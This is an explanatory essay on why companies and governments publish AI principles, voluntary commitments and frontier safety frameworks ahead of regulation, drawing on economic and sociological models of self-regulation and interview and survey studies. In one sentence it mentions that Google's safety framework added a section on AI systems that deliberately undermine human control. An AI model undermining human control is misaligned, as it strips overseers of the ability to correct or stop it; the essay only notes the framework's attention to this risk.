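# Why organizations adopt AI principles before regulation, and what early adoption predicts

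## What AI principles are and why their timing matters

AI principles are public statements of how an organization will and will not build or use artificial intelligence (AI), made without any legal requirement. Companies, government departments, international bodies, professional societies and charities have all written them. A first wave came out between 2016 and 2019, several years before the first broad laws on AI.

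The timing of AI principles raises two questions. The first is why an organization would limit itself before a law it expects or fears, a practice called anticipatory self-regulation. The second is whether outsiders can use early adoption to predict how the organization will behave once a law arrives. A regulator might hope that early adopters will be more likely to obey the law, or suspect that they will be the most effective at lobbying, and both could be true of the same firm.

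### Principles, commitments and frameworks

In June 2018, Google published AI principles with seven objectives, including that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be accountable to people and respect privacy. It also named four kinds of AI it "will not design or deploy": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Violations of the exclusions are easier to identify than violations of the objectives. Outsiders could recognize a contract to build a weapon, but it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break a promise to make systems "appropriately cautious". Even the exclusions allowed Google to proceed with a risky technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges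 Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, chief executive Sundar Pichai did not specify how the company would be held accountable for following the principles.

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) is an even shorter example, from the public sector, with one sentence for each principle. The department's AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, both in and out of combat. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The list does not forbid any uses. An advisory board spent 15 months on the wording.

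A voluntary commitment is narrower. It is a specific public promise that no law directly enforces, often made jointly by several firms to a government. Gaps are easier to see in a promise this specific. For example, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) points out that the promise to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content covered sound and images but apparently not text.

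Frontier safety frameworks are the most technical of these documents, and only developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models write them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Typically, a developer picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, sets a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and says which safeguards it will apply if a model crosses it. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold in biology at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches this level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert create a dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

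The frameworks differ considerably in how much they bind companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by that December. All twelve described measures against misuse of a released model. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

Organizations also rewrite all of these documents. In February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives and four exclusions with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Fortune (2025) reported that the pledges on weapons and surveillance were gone. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI* (2025), did not mention them, but described AI as having become as pervasive as mobile phones and cited global competition for leadership in the field. It also extended Google's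 frontier safety framework, adding, among other things, a section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google's current *AI Principles* keeps some of the old language, including the weighing of benefits against risks and references to international law and human rights. But the pledges Google removed were the part an outsider could most easily have checked. Anyone who asks whether Google has "kept its principles" therefore has to specify which document and version they mean.

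Organizations sometimes change what a term covers while keeping the term itself. The Defense Department still uses "Responsible AI" for how it puts its 2020 principles into practice. But according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a January 2026 strategy clarified that the term now includes using models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

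### A short timeline

Organizations first published a wave of general documents. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 published between 2016 and July 2019. Public bodies produced 50 of them, companies 20 and non-governmental organizations 18. Companies then made joint commitments to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The UK government announced that 16 companies had signed up in Seoul and that leading developers would publish safety frameworks. Binding law on advanced AI followed, with the European Union's AI Act in 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025.

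An early adopter is an organization that published principles or joined a scheme well before most of its peers. The label depends on the document and the cut-off date. Google describes itself as among the first organizations to publish AI principles, in 2018, and it would count as early by most measures. But it published its frontier safety framework in 2024, after Anthropic had published the first version of its own in September 2023. The same company could therefore count as an early adopter in a study of principles but not in a study of frameworks.

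### Why an organization might move first

One common explanation for early adoption is legitimacy, the belief among the public, customers and officials that an organization acts properly and should be allowed to keep running its own affairs. A company whose product alarms people has a reason to protect that belief before anyone demands that it do so.

Another motive is the wish to shape coming rules. A company that has already written down what responsible AI means can hand lawmakers a draft. It may also persuade them not to legislate at all. This is preemption by self-regulation, in which voluntary restraint lowers the demand for a law, so legislators pass a weaker one or none. (It differs from federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law.) Ee and O'Brien thought the White House commitments might become either a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

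AI companies compete for a limited supply of skilled researchers, some of whom care what their work is for. Principles may also help companies recruit or keep these researchers.

A firm may also adopt principles early because it expects a law and wants to start on the testing and record-keeping, which cost more when done in a hurry. Or its leaders may simply be worried about the technology and want to handle it carefully.

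The Google case shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Dozens resigned the following month, and the principles appeared in June, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). That sequence suggests that Google was responding to its staff. But the issue was also a public controversy by then, so a desire for legitimacy would explain the timing about as well, and Google wrote of "a deep responsibility to get this right". All of these motives may have played a part. Staff objections have also outlasted the weapons pledge. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, over its military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of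 Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), though one resignation is little evidence of how many employees feel the same way.

Schiff and colleagues sorted the motives behind these documents into six types. They warned that the stated motive may not be the actual one and that an organization may have several at once. They had no systematic method for determining which motives applied.

Costly signals partly solve this problem. A costly signal is an act that reveals an organization's intentions because an insincere organization would lose too much by copying it. For example, a used-car seller might offer to pay for every repair in the first year, which a seller who knew the gearbox was failing would lose money by doing. By this standard, a page of principles is weak evidence because almost any organization can write one. Letting independent outsiders inspect the work is better evidence, and Schiff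 and colleagues treat willingness to accept such scrutiny as a mark of seriousness. Giving up a paying customer should count too, although the circumstances matter. Only days before it published its principles, Google confirmed that it would not renew the Maven contract, but staff were already resigning, so keeping the contract would also have hurt the company.

### Keeping a promise, obeying a law and lobbying over it

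Knowing why an organization adopted AI principles is not enough to tell whether it will follow them. A company that published principles for cynical reasons can still keep them because its employees and the press are watching, and sincere founders can break a promise when money runs short. Separate evidence is therefore needed on follow-through, which means doing what one has voluntarily promised.

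Decoupling is a gap between the policy an organization still publishes and what it does day to day. For example, a café might have a sign telling staff to wash their hands but no soap at the sink. This can happen without dishonesty. The manager who put up the sign may believe that someone else buys the soap, and an AI ethics team may write careful guidelines that the product engineers never read. It is less clear how to classify an organization that withdraws a promise, as Google did with weapons. Withdrawal could reasonably count as breaking the promise or as ending the commitment, so anyone scoring companies on follow-through has to choose one reading and say so.

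Compliance means meeting a binding legal duty, which is different from follow-through. A firm may keep a promise that no law requires and still miss a legal deadline, or it may abandon the promise and stay within the law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their own framework, so breaking a promise in that framework can also break the law.

Lobbying, the attempt to influence what lawmakers and regulators write, is separate from compliance, but early adopters may be better at both because both draw on the same resources. A company that has spent years testing models and writing up the results has people who can fill in a regulator's forms and can also explain to a legislator, with some authority, why a particular clause would not work. Good lobbying can also produce good compliance. If a company persuades a legislature to make its existing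 practice the legal standard, it complies from the first day without changing anything, so its clean record doesn't show that the law restrained it.

Companies also lobby for laws. A firm that already pays for safety testing has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too, and a firm whose leaders fear the technology may want a law for that reason. The same firm may support a bill in public and ask for softer penalties in private. Finding out whether early adopters push for or against regulation therefore requires knowing their positions on particular bills, and preferably on particular clauses, not just how much they spend on lobbying.

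### What a fair test requires

Suppose a law requires AI developers to file a safety report, and nine out of ten early adopters of AI principles file on time, compared with six out of ten other firms. This difference alone would not show that adopting principles early makes companies more law-abiding. Several conditions would have to hold to support even a weaker claim.

One requirement for testing what early adoption predicts is a set of adoption dates, with a cut-off fixed in advance. A researcher who chooses the cut-off after seeing which firms behaved well can produce almost any result. A single adoption date also leaves out later revisions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. A company may have adopted principles early and weakened them later, or started with vague ones and tightened them.

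A comparison group is just as necessary, made up of firms that are covered by the same law but adopted principles late or never. If nine out of ten early adopters file on time, that means very little until we know the rate among the other firms. Even if only six out of ten of those do, the gap may be a selection effect, meaning that the two groups already differed before adoption. Drivers who take an advanced driving course may have fewer accidents afterwards, but careful people are the most likely to sign up, and they probably had fewer accidents before. Early adopters of AI principles may likewise be larger firms with bigger legal departments, which would file on time whatever they had published. It helps to compare firms of similar size, and to check whether the same gap existed under older laws, such as privacy laws, before any of the firms had AI principles.

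A selection effect matters more for some decisions than for others. A regulator deciding which firms to inspect first can use early adoption as a predictor of good conduct even if it doesn't cause that conduct. But a government deciding whether to encourage voluntary principles needs to know whether adopting them improves conduct. If principles only identify firms that were already careful, persuading careless firms to publish some will achieve nothing.

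The last requirement is an outcome that researchers measure after the law takes effect. Before then, they can observe follow-through and declarations of intent, but not compliance. Conduct during this period can also mislead, because every firm has an extra reason to look responsible while legislators are deciding how strict to be, and that reason weakens after the vote. Much lobbying takes place while the law is still a draft, so a study of both compliance and lobbying needs records from before and after the law takes effect.

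Any study of frontier AI companies will have a small sample. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and four joined later, but by December 2025 METR had found only twelve published frameworks. In a sample of twelve, one company changing its conduct shifts the result by about eight percentage points.

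## What theories of self-regulation predict

Researchers have only a dozen frontier safety frameworks to study, so they cannot learn much about motives by counting adopters. They can learn more by asking what each motive predicts about a company's other behavior, such as which bills it would oppose and what it would do once the pressure eased. Economists and sociologists worked out such predictions well before AI principles existed, mostly by thinking about schools, hospitals and polluting factories.

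### Restraint that makes a campaign not worth its cost

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the economic account of how self-regulation can preempt law. Campaigners for a law have to organize, gather evidence and lobby, and they will do so only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the money and effort. An industry can therefore prevent a campaign by improving matters itself, up to the point where the further improvement from a law would no longer justify one.

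Suppose a law would be worth 60 to the public and cost the industry 50, and campaigning for it would cost 25. If the industry does nothing, campaigners spend 25 to gain 60, the law passes and the industry pays 50. But the industry moves first and anticipates this, so it adopts a voluntary restraint that is worth 35 to the public and costs the industry 20. The law would now add only 25, which is what the campaign would cost, so no campaign starts (assuming that campaigners don't campaign when they would only break even).

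The public nets 35 either way, because it would have spent 25 campaigning for a law worth 60 to it. The industry pays 20 instead of 50 and keeps the whole saving of 30. Maxwell and colleagues treat this as a variant of the familiar problem of a firm trying to keep a competitor out of its market, except that the industry deters campaigners by making them better off. But people who would never have given time or money to the campaign lose out, because they get a share of 35 instead of a share of 60.

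The restraint an industry needs to head off a law equals the value of the law minus the cost of campaigning for it, so less restraint is needed as that cost rises. The table below shows this for different campaign costs, assuming that each further step of restraint costs the industry more than the last.

| Cost of a campaign | Restraint needed (value to the public) | Cost of restraint to industry | Industry's saving compared with the law |
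|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 25 | 35 | 20 | 30 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 44 |
| 60 or more | 0 | 0 | None, as no law was coming |

A scandal that makes campaigning cheaper should therefore lead an industry to restrain itself more. The industry also has a reason to make campaigning more expensive. Raising the campaign's cost from 25 to 45 would save the industry 14 in restraint, so it would pay up to 14 for lobbying that did this. On this account, it makes sense for an industry to make voluntary promises while lobbying against a bill.

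In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, a 2003 article in the magazine *Regulation*, Lyon added that campaigners who hold off keep their resources and can still press for a law if the industry's efforts disappoint them. This safeguard works only if they can see what the industry does. If they expect it to deliver only half of the promised 35, the law would add 42.5 and they will campaign. If they believe a promise the industry doesn't intend to keep, they won't campaign and will get nothing. AI principles that nobody can check could mislead campaigners in this way.

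Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. This fits the model, but people who join conservation groups may also boycott polluters or refuse to work for them, so firms could have made the same cuts without considering regulation.

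The example treats the industry as a single firm. Suppose instead that it consists of ten equal firms, each of which would pay 5 under the law, or 2 if all ten restrain themselves. Each firm would prefer that the others do the work. If two refuse, the remaining eight have to supply the full 35, or about 4.4 each instead of 3.5. That might cost each of them 3, which is still better than the law. If only six took part, each would have to deliver slightly less than the 6 the law would require, so the scheme could still survive. With five, each would have to deliver 7. They would do better to accept the law, and the scheme would collapse.

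A trade association can limit this free-riding by making restraint a condition of membership. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US chemical manufacturers' association required its members to follow a health, safety and environmental program called Responsible Care. According to *Regulation*, the program's main goals included regaining society's trust and preventing excessive government intervention, and a former president of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate". *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2018) found in survey experiments that voluntary programs reduced demand for strict rules most when every company in an industry joined.

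Government-sponsored schemes may need a different explanation. Earlier economists had treated them as a cheap way to preempt a threatened regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) presented a model in which they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. The Clinton administration, for example, had given up on an energy tax by June 1993 and turned to subsidies and voluntary programs later that year. Either explanation could fit the commitments that AI companies make to a government. If a law was close, the promises may have displaced it, but if no law could have passed, the public lost nothing by accepting them. Even then, they have a drawback in the longer run, as Regulation points out, because an industry that expects a mild voluntary program to replace a defeated bill has more reason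 to fight the bill.

### How an active regulator changes who gains

In the preemption model, each step happens once, and a law passes only if campaigners spend resources to get it. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model a game that unfolds over time between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who can impose rules. The firm can regulate itself to prevent or end a boycott, or to keep the regulator away. "Private politics" is their term for activism and self-regulation, which bypass the state. They find that who gains from private politics depends on whether there is an active regulator.

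Suppose restraint would cost a firm 10 a year and there is no active regulator. The firm would not restrain itself if activists left it alone. But they threaten a boycott that would cost it 15 a year, so it restrains itself to avoid one. The activists get restraint they could not have had otherwise, and the firm is 10 a year worse off than if they had left it alone.

The option of self-regulation can leave the activists worse off if a regulator would otherwise impose the same restraint at once. Writing and enforcing rules is expensive, so the regulator has a reason to wait and see whether the firm will act on its own. If the firm holds out for two years before it does, it saves 20 and the activists lose two years of protection.

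These numbers are illustrative, but the reversal is Egorov and Harstad's result, and it qualifies the conclusion that preemption leaves the public no worse off. A model in which everything happens once leaves out the harm caused by delay. Self-regulation does, however, save administrative costs that taxpayers would otherwise bear.

Adopting the same AI principles could therefore be a defeat for a company in one setting and a success in another. Google's staff revolt over Project Maven in 2018 looks a lot like a boycott at a time when no AI regulator was likely to step in. If so, the company gave something up and the protesters gained. A company that published the same text while a legislature was ready to act might be trying to delay regulation. Egorov and Harstad note that their predictions fit the fact that the United States has more activism and self-regulation, while Europe has more public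 regulation. This is fairly weak support, since the two regions differ in many other ways.

### Supporting a law that costs rivals more

A firm can profit from a law that costs it money if the law costs its competitors more. Suppose a law would require every AI developer to spend 10 a year on testing, and one company already spends 8. The law would cost that company an extra 2, and a rival that does no testing the full 10. If the rival then raises its prices and the company wins business worth 5 from it, the company comes out 3 ahead and should support the law. Economists call this raising rivals' costs (Salop and Scheffman 1983, cited in Innes and Sam 2008).

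Regulation gives the example of DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. By the 1970s its patents had expired and its profit margins on CFCs were fairly low. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production because CFCs damage the ozone layer. After stronger evidence of the damage emerged in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. In June 1990 governments tightened the protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont gained the most from the change because it had a substantial lead in making substitutes.

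By committing itself to the switch, DuPont gave regulators more credible evidence that it was affordable than a lobbyist's assurances could. If one company could switch voluntarily, others could presumably do so if required to. The phase-out brought large environmental benefits, which probably outweighed any loss of competition. But a regulator who mainly wanted to help a domestic firm could use the same kind of evidence to impose a rule that did little except raise prices.

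Such a strategy requires real restraint, since a vague statement would give regulators no information about costs. It also suits a single leading firm better than a whole industry, and it gives that firm a reason to lobby for a law. The law's details matter, because firms that made voluntary efforts early are more likely to support a law that gives them credit. The aluminum producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level when it decided to testify for mandatory climate legislation, and it wanted the allocation of emissions permits to take past cuts into account. California's SB 53 may have a similar effect, since its requirement to write and publish a safety framework costs least for a developer that already has one.

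### Copying respected organizations

All these economic models assume that restraint changes something outside the company. Sociologists have also tried to explain why organizations adopt policies that may change very little.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many policies, departments and procedures because society expects a proper organization to have them, whether or not they help with the work. They called these expectations "myths" because people take them for granted. Conforming gives an organization legitimacy, which brings money, support and some protection from awkward questions. Failing to conform makes it look negligent, so a company needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them. Similarly, managers whose plans have failed can use the company's economic forecasts to show that they acted prudently, even if nobody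 read or believed the forecasts.

Conforming creates a practical problem, because general rules often fit particular jobs badly and rules from different sources conflict. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations deal with this by separating the policy from daily work, which they called decoupling, and by minimizing inspection because it would expose the gap. Accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They thought that staff who believe in the policy may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

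Their theory applies best where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can find fault with a car more easily than with a high school graduate's education. By the same reasoning, decoupling should be more common for AI principles such as "be socially beneficial" than for a promise to run a named test before release.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell developed the other half of the argument, about why organizations come to resemble one another, in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983). They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organization depends on, such as the state. Mimetic pressure is the tendency to copy others when it is unclear what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members take the same ideas from one employer to the next. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*,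 describes how these pressures affected WNET, a New York public television station. The station relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had to avoid upsetting critics in Washington. It also took consultants' advice to adopt a more top-down structure, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

In his lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) set out the conditions under which organizations become alike. Fierce competition on performance is enough by itself. Without it, organizations in a well-structured field may still converge if they face common regulation, cannot easily define success, or answer to an active profession or certifier. Success was clearly hard to define in AI ethics in the late 2010s, because there was no agreed measure of a fair or beneficial system.

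Institutional theory predicts that organizations will publish similar AI principles but behave quite differently. Similar texts are weak evidence of copying, however, because companies that face the same danger or have signed the same joint commitment would write similar documents without copying each other. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum writes that many researchers made a related mistake by treating similarity as the cause of a practice's spread, when the original theory treated it as a result. Evidence of decoupling, a gap between stated principles and practice, is more useful, but researchers need access to daily practice to find it.

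Copying also explains later sets of AI principles better than the first ones, because the first adopters had little to copy. Meyer and Rowan even expected organizations to lose legitimacy by innovating in important ways. The theory also explains less about how respected practices die out, a gap that Powell listed among his own criticisms of the 1983 article. It is therefore hard to apply to Google's withdrawal of its weapons pledge in 2025. However, Google kept the title "AI Principles" when it dropped the exclusions, which is roughly what one would expect of a company that still valued the respected form.

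### Signals to scarce staff

Malhotra (2019) describes a common view that companies go beyond the law to look good to customers and employees, and mentions evidence that customers care more about price. Employees may be the more important audience for an AI company.

The costly signal idea explains which promises should impress researchers. Suppose researchers dislike weapons work but cannot see what a company is planning, and a reputation for avoiding such work is worth 6 to any company because it makes hiring easier. A company with little interest in weapons loses 2 by renouncing them, while one that hopes for military contracts loses 10. The first company makes the pledge and the second doesn't, so researchers can tell them apart. If both companies instead publish a general statement about responsibility, at a cost of 1 each, researchers can't learn from it which company wants weapons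 work.

The theory therefore predicts that a company trying to attract staff will adopt specific exclusions, and will do so when skilled people are scarce or protesting. Its practice should also stay closer to its pledges than that of a company that only needs to satisfy the public, at least on matters its employees can see. But it will keep a pledge only while the benefits exceed the cost. If weapons contracts became more lucrative, so that renouncing them cost the first company 7 instead of 2, it would withdraw the pledge even if its researchers cared as much as before.

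### Telling the motives apart

The table lists what each motive implies on its own. It includes preparation for an expected law and conviction (the leaders' own worry about the technology), which need less theory to explain. The predictions about lobbying are least certain for the legitimacy and staff motives, because neither depends on the content of a law.

| Motive | When adoption occurs | How deep it goes | How the organization lobbies | How it complies with a later law | What happens when the pressure fades |
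|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | When a law looks likely but has not passed | Just far enough to stop a campaign | Against binding rules, with the voluntary scheme as a substitute | Does the minimum | Restraint shrinks |
| Legitimacy | After public criticism, or once respected peers have adopted | Respected wording, with varied practice | Mainly against close inspection | Good paperwork, uneven practice | The text survives while peers keep theirs |
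| Attracting staff | When skilled people are scarce or protesting | Specific limits that staff care about | Avoids positions that staff would resent | Best where staff can see | Pledges lapse as hiring gets easier |
| Raising rivals' costs | When the firm can restrain itself more cheaply than rivals | Deep enough to prove that it is affordable | For a law, especially clauses that cost rivals more | Well, from the first day | Restraint ends if a law looks hopeless |
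| Preparation | Once the firm expects a law | Close to the expected duties | For clear rules that match its existing practice | Well and early | Work stops if the bill dies |
| Conviction | At any time | Deep, even where nobody can check | For strict rules, including ones that cost it more than rivals | Beyond the minimum | Restraint continues |

When a company adopts principles, it is almost impossible to tell whether it is trying to preempt a law or seeking legitimacy. A scandal makes a law more likely and damages public trust at the same time, so a company that publishes principles a month later could be responding to either. Its lobbying is better evidence, since preemption implies opposition to a binding law. Its behavior after a bill has died would also help if the public were still angry, because a company that only wanted to stop the bill would put less effort into its principles,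 while one that needed public approval would keep up its efforts.

A company may support regulation because it fears the technology or because it wants to raise its rivals' costs. Either motive would lead it to restrain itself seriously and ask for a law, so its support does not show which motive it has. A better test is whether it accepts a clause that would cost it more than its competitors. A company that wants an advantage should oppose the clause, while one that fears the technology might accept it. Even a sincere company, however, could oppose the clause because it was badly drafted.

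We can infer very little about a company's motive from good compliance. Theory predicts good compliance whether the company adopted principles to prepare for regulation, out of conviction, or to raise rivals' costs. It also predicts good compliance from a company that wanted to preempt regulation, if legislators adopt that company's scheme. The compliance record may also be misleading. Innes and Sam include lighter scrutiny from the authorities among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts. If officials inspect early adopters less often, they will find fewer violations among them even if those firms obey the law no better than others.

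Withdrawals are more informative, though they usually rule out only some of the motives. Google could have removed its exclusions because the threat of law had faded, its peers' views of what was respectable had changed, or its staff had lost bargaining power. The removal is harder to explain if Google had adopted the exclusions out of a conviction that it should never build weapons, unless its leaders later changed their minds.

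## What documents and insiders say about motives

A company's behavior after the pressure on it fades can help identify its motives, but researchers may have to wait years to observe it. They can get evidence sooner by reading what organizations wrote about their principles and questioning the people who work there. This evidence confirms that several of the motives in the theories exist, but it is much less useful for showing which mattered most.

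### Six motives in the documents

Schiff and colleagues grouped their six types of motive for publishing AI ethics documents into three pairs. The pairs cover what an organization wants to achieve, whether its audience is its own staff or the outside world, and how it wants others to see it. The examples in the table come from their paper and from a longer work by Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*.

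| Pair | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Social responsibility: doing good and reducing harm | The software company SAP wrote that it wanted "to help the world run better" |
| Ends | Competitive advantage, economic or political | Mexico's strategy anticipated "an early mover advantage" for the first countries to announce one |
| Audiences | Strategic planning: changing the organization itself | France, Qatar and Mexico described their documents as blueprints or starting points for further planning |
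| Audiences | Strategic intervention: changing the law, the market or public debate | Microsoft argued that good regulation requires "sufficient time to identify and articulate key principles" |
| Signals | Signaling social responsibility, sincerely or not | None, because Schiff and colleagues chose not to attribute this motive to any particular organization |
| Signals | Signaling leadership | India's strategy listed the countries that already had one and concluded that India should "take the plunge" |

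A company might try to delay a law because it wants to protect its profits or because it believes an early law would do more harm than good. Both would count as strategic intervention.

Microsoft is the clearest corporate example. In *The Future Computed*, a 2018 book that Schiff and colleagues quote, it accepted that regulation would come in "more than a couple of years" but almost certainly less than two decades. It argued that the technology had to mature before anyone could write rules for it. That argument is consistent with both the firm in Egorov and Harstad's model, which gains from every year that a regulator waits, and a company that sincerely thought lawmakers didn't yet understand AI.

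Governments were franker than companies, at least about status. In their strategies, Mexico took pride in joining an "elite club" of countries, and Qatar said that everyone should look up to it as a role model. Officials lose nothing by telling voters that their country is competing. But a company would undermine its own principles by writing that it had published them to avoid a law, so the absence of such statements from corporate documents is little evidence that companies lacked that motive. Unflattering admissions are better evidence than flattering statements, but there are few of them.

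The typology has no separate category for attracting staff, although signaling social responsibility could include it.

### How company documents differ from others

The topics companies choose to write about might offer clues to their motives, even when they don't state them. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared 112 documents from 25 countries, dating from January 2016 to July 2019. Public bodies produced 54 of them, companies 26 and non-governmental organizations (NGOs) 32. Two researchers read each document and scored it on 25 ethical topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion.

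Company documents covered 12 topics on average, compared with 16.6 for those from public bodies and 15.5 for those from NGOs. Only about one company document in five discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, while more than half of the public bodies' documents did. Companies seem to have written about three-quarters of their documents without outside participation. They gave relatively high priority to social responsibility and trust, and to problems that engineers might fix, such as biased algorithms.

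Schiff and colleagues suggest that this pattern may reflect "a signaling strategy that in part substitutes for genuine concern". A more innocent explanation is that the company documents were shorter, averaging 14 pages compared with 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs, and so had less room for additional topics. When the researchers left out topics that a document didn't mention, the depth of discussion was about the same in all three sectors. Companies may also think that some issues, such as unemployment, are the government's responsibility. Public bodies had interests of their own, since they wrote a great deal about economic growth without paying correspondingly more attention to inequality or human rights.

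The early company documents lack legal detail, which is some evidence that preparing for regulation was not their main purpose. A firm preparing for a particular law would probably discuss its requirements. However, there was no broad AI law to discuss before 2019, and legal departments could have been preparing in unpublished files.

Schiff and colleagues also considered recording whether each document proposed any monitoring of its own principles, and found that almost none did. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this, since organizations that separate policy from practice tend to avoid inspection. But such proposals were also missing from documents by other kinds of organizations, so their absence is weak evidence that companies were less sincere.

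These documents predate frontier safety frameworks. *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars* (Lee, 2026) proposes a closer reading of more recent governance documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Lee would split each document into sentences and clauses, then record who bears responsibility in each (the company, the AI system, users or developers) and how much the wording hedges. For example, "We will test every model" commits a company to more than "testing should take place where appropriate". Lee also asks whether the documents rank competing values clearly enough to settle a conflict between, say, safety and innovation. The project report presents the method but no results, so it doesn't yet show whether the four companies differ. Any results will be better evidence of how much each company was willing to promise than of its motives.

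### Why some companies go beyond the law

People inside companies can describe reasons that their employers would not publish. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) is based on interviews that the first author conducted with 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. All had worked at a company whose algorithms raised ethical concerns, and all had some insight into or control over how it set priorities. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. The researchers labeled the ideas in the interviews and grouped the 967 distinct labels into six broad themes. They asked what leads companies to devote more resources to responsible AI, which is a wider question than why companies publish principles.

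Wang and colleagues found two reasons why regulatory pressure might lead a company to do more than the law requires. One was to prepare for stricter rules. A participant at a financial company with more than 50,000 employees said it already followed a much stricter standard than the existing one because the rules might change. The other was to show regulators that self-regulation was enough. A participant at an entertainment company, also with more than 50,000 employees, warned that if companies didn't act voluntarily, stricter requirements were likely to follow and might be harder to meet than voluntary ones.

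These correspond closely to the preparation and preemption motives, and the same expected law can produce both. The two motives are also hard to separate within one company. The entertainment participant argued elsewhere in the interview that adjusting early would be easier than scrambling later, and would probably keep the company closer to what it was already doing. Someone with that view might hope to prevent a strict law and still want to be ready for one.

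Another participant from finance saw a reason not to go further, because a company's extra efforts may conflict with a future law it cannot predict. For example, a bank might start recording its customers' ethnicity to check a lending model for bias, and a new law might then forbid it from holding such data. Uncertainty about regulation can therefore discourage early adoption as well as encourage it, and regulators who want companies to prepare have to give them some idea of what the law will require.

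All 16 participants cited bad publicity as a major motive. This supports the legitimacy explanation, but companies may also stay quiet to avoid bad publicity. A participant from a social media company said that it was working on responsible AI but was too afraid of criticism to talk about the work or otherwise make it visible. Anyone who identifies early adopters by their published principles would miss this company.

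Some companies had a commercial motive that has little to do with regulation. One participant at a large electronics company thought it was easier to compete with better-funded rivals on responsibility than on generative AI. But the participant from the entertainment company pointed out that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so companies don't have to do much to demonstrate it.

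Interviews can establish that a motive exists, as when someone who helped set a company's priorities says it did voluntary work to preempt stricter rules. But interviews with 16 people recruited through personal networks, social media and referrals cannot show how common that motive is among companies in general. They also cannot show whether it was decisive, because that depends on what the company would have done without it, which even the executives who made the decision might not know. These interviews took place about five years after Google published its AI principles, so participants may misremember why companies adopted the first ones.

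### What the surveys add

Surveys could measure how common each motive is, but only if enough of the right people answer. For *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz surveyed US companies between February and July 2023, with funding from the technology company Cisco. An association of privacy professionals emailed the questionnaire to 35,000 people, and other groups also circulated it. The researchers received 75 usable responses, or roughly two for every thousand people contacted. Most came from large companies, and the researchers warn that companies with well-developed programs may have been more likely to reply.

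Of these respondents, 59% said their company had AI ethics principles. When asked how much value companies got from managing AI responsibly, they consistently rated being better prepared for regulation above reducing the chance of regulation or influencing its content. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that respondents may have seen new laws as inevitable.

This slightly favors preparation over preemption. The question was about the value a company had gained, which may differ from what it had hoped for. A company that adopted principles to prevent a law would report that they had done little to prevent it if legislators drafted one anyway. Timing also matters, because by 2023 the European Union was well on its way to passing its AI Act, while in 2018 a company could more reasonably have hoped that no such law would come.

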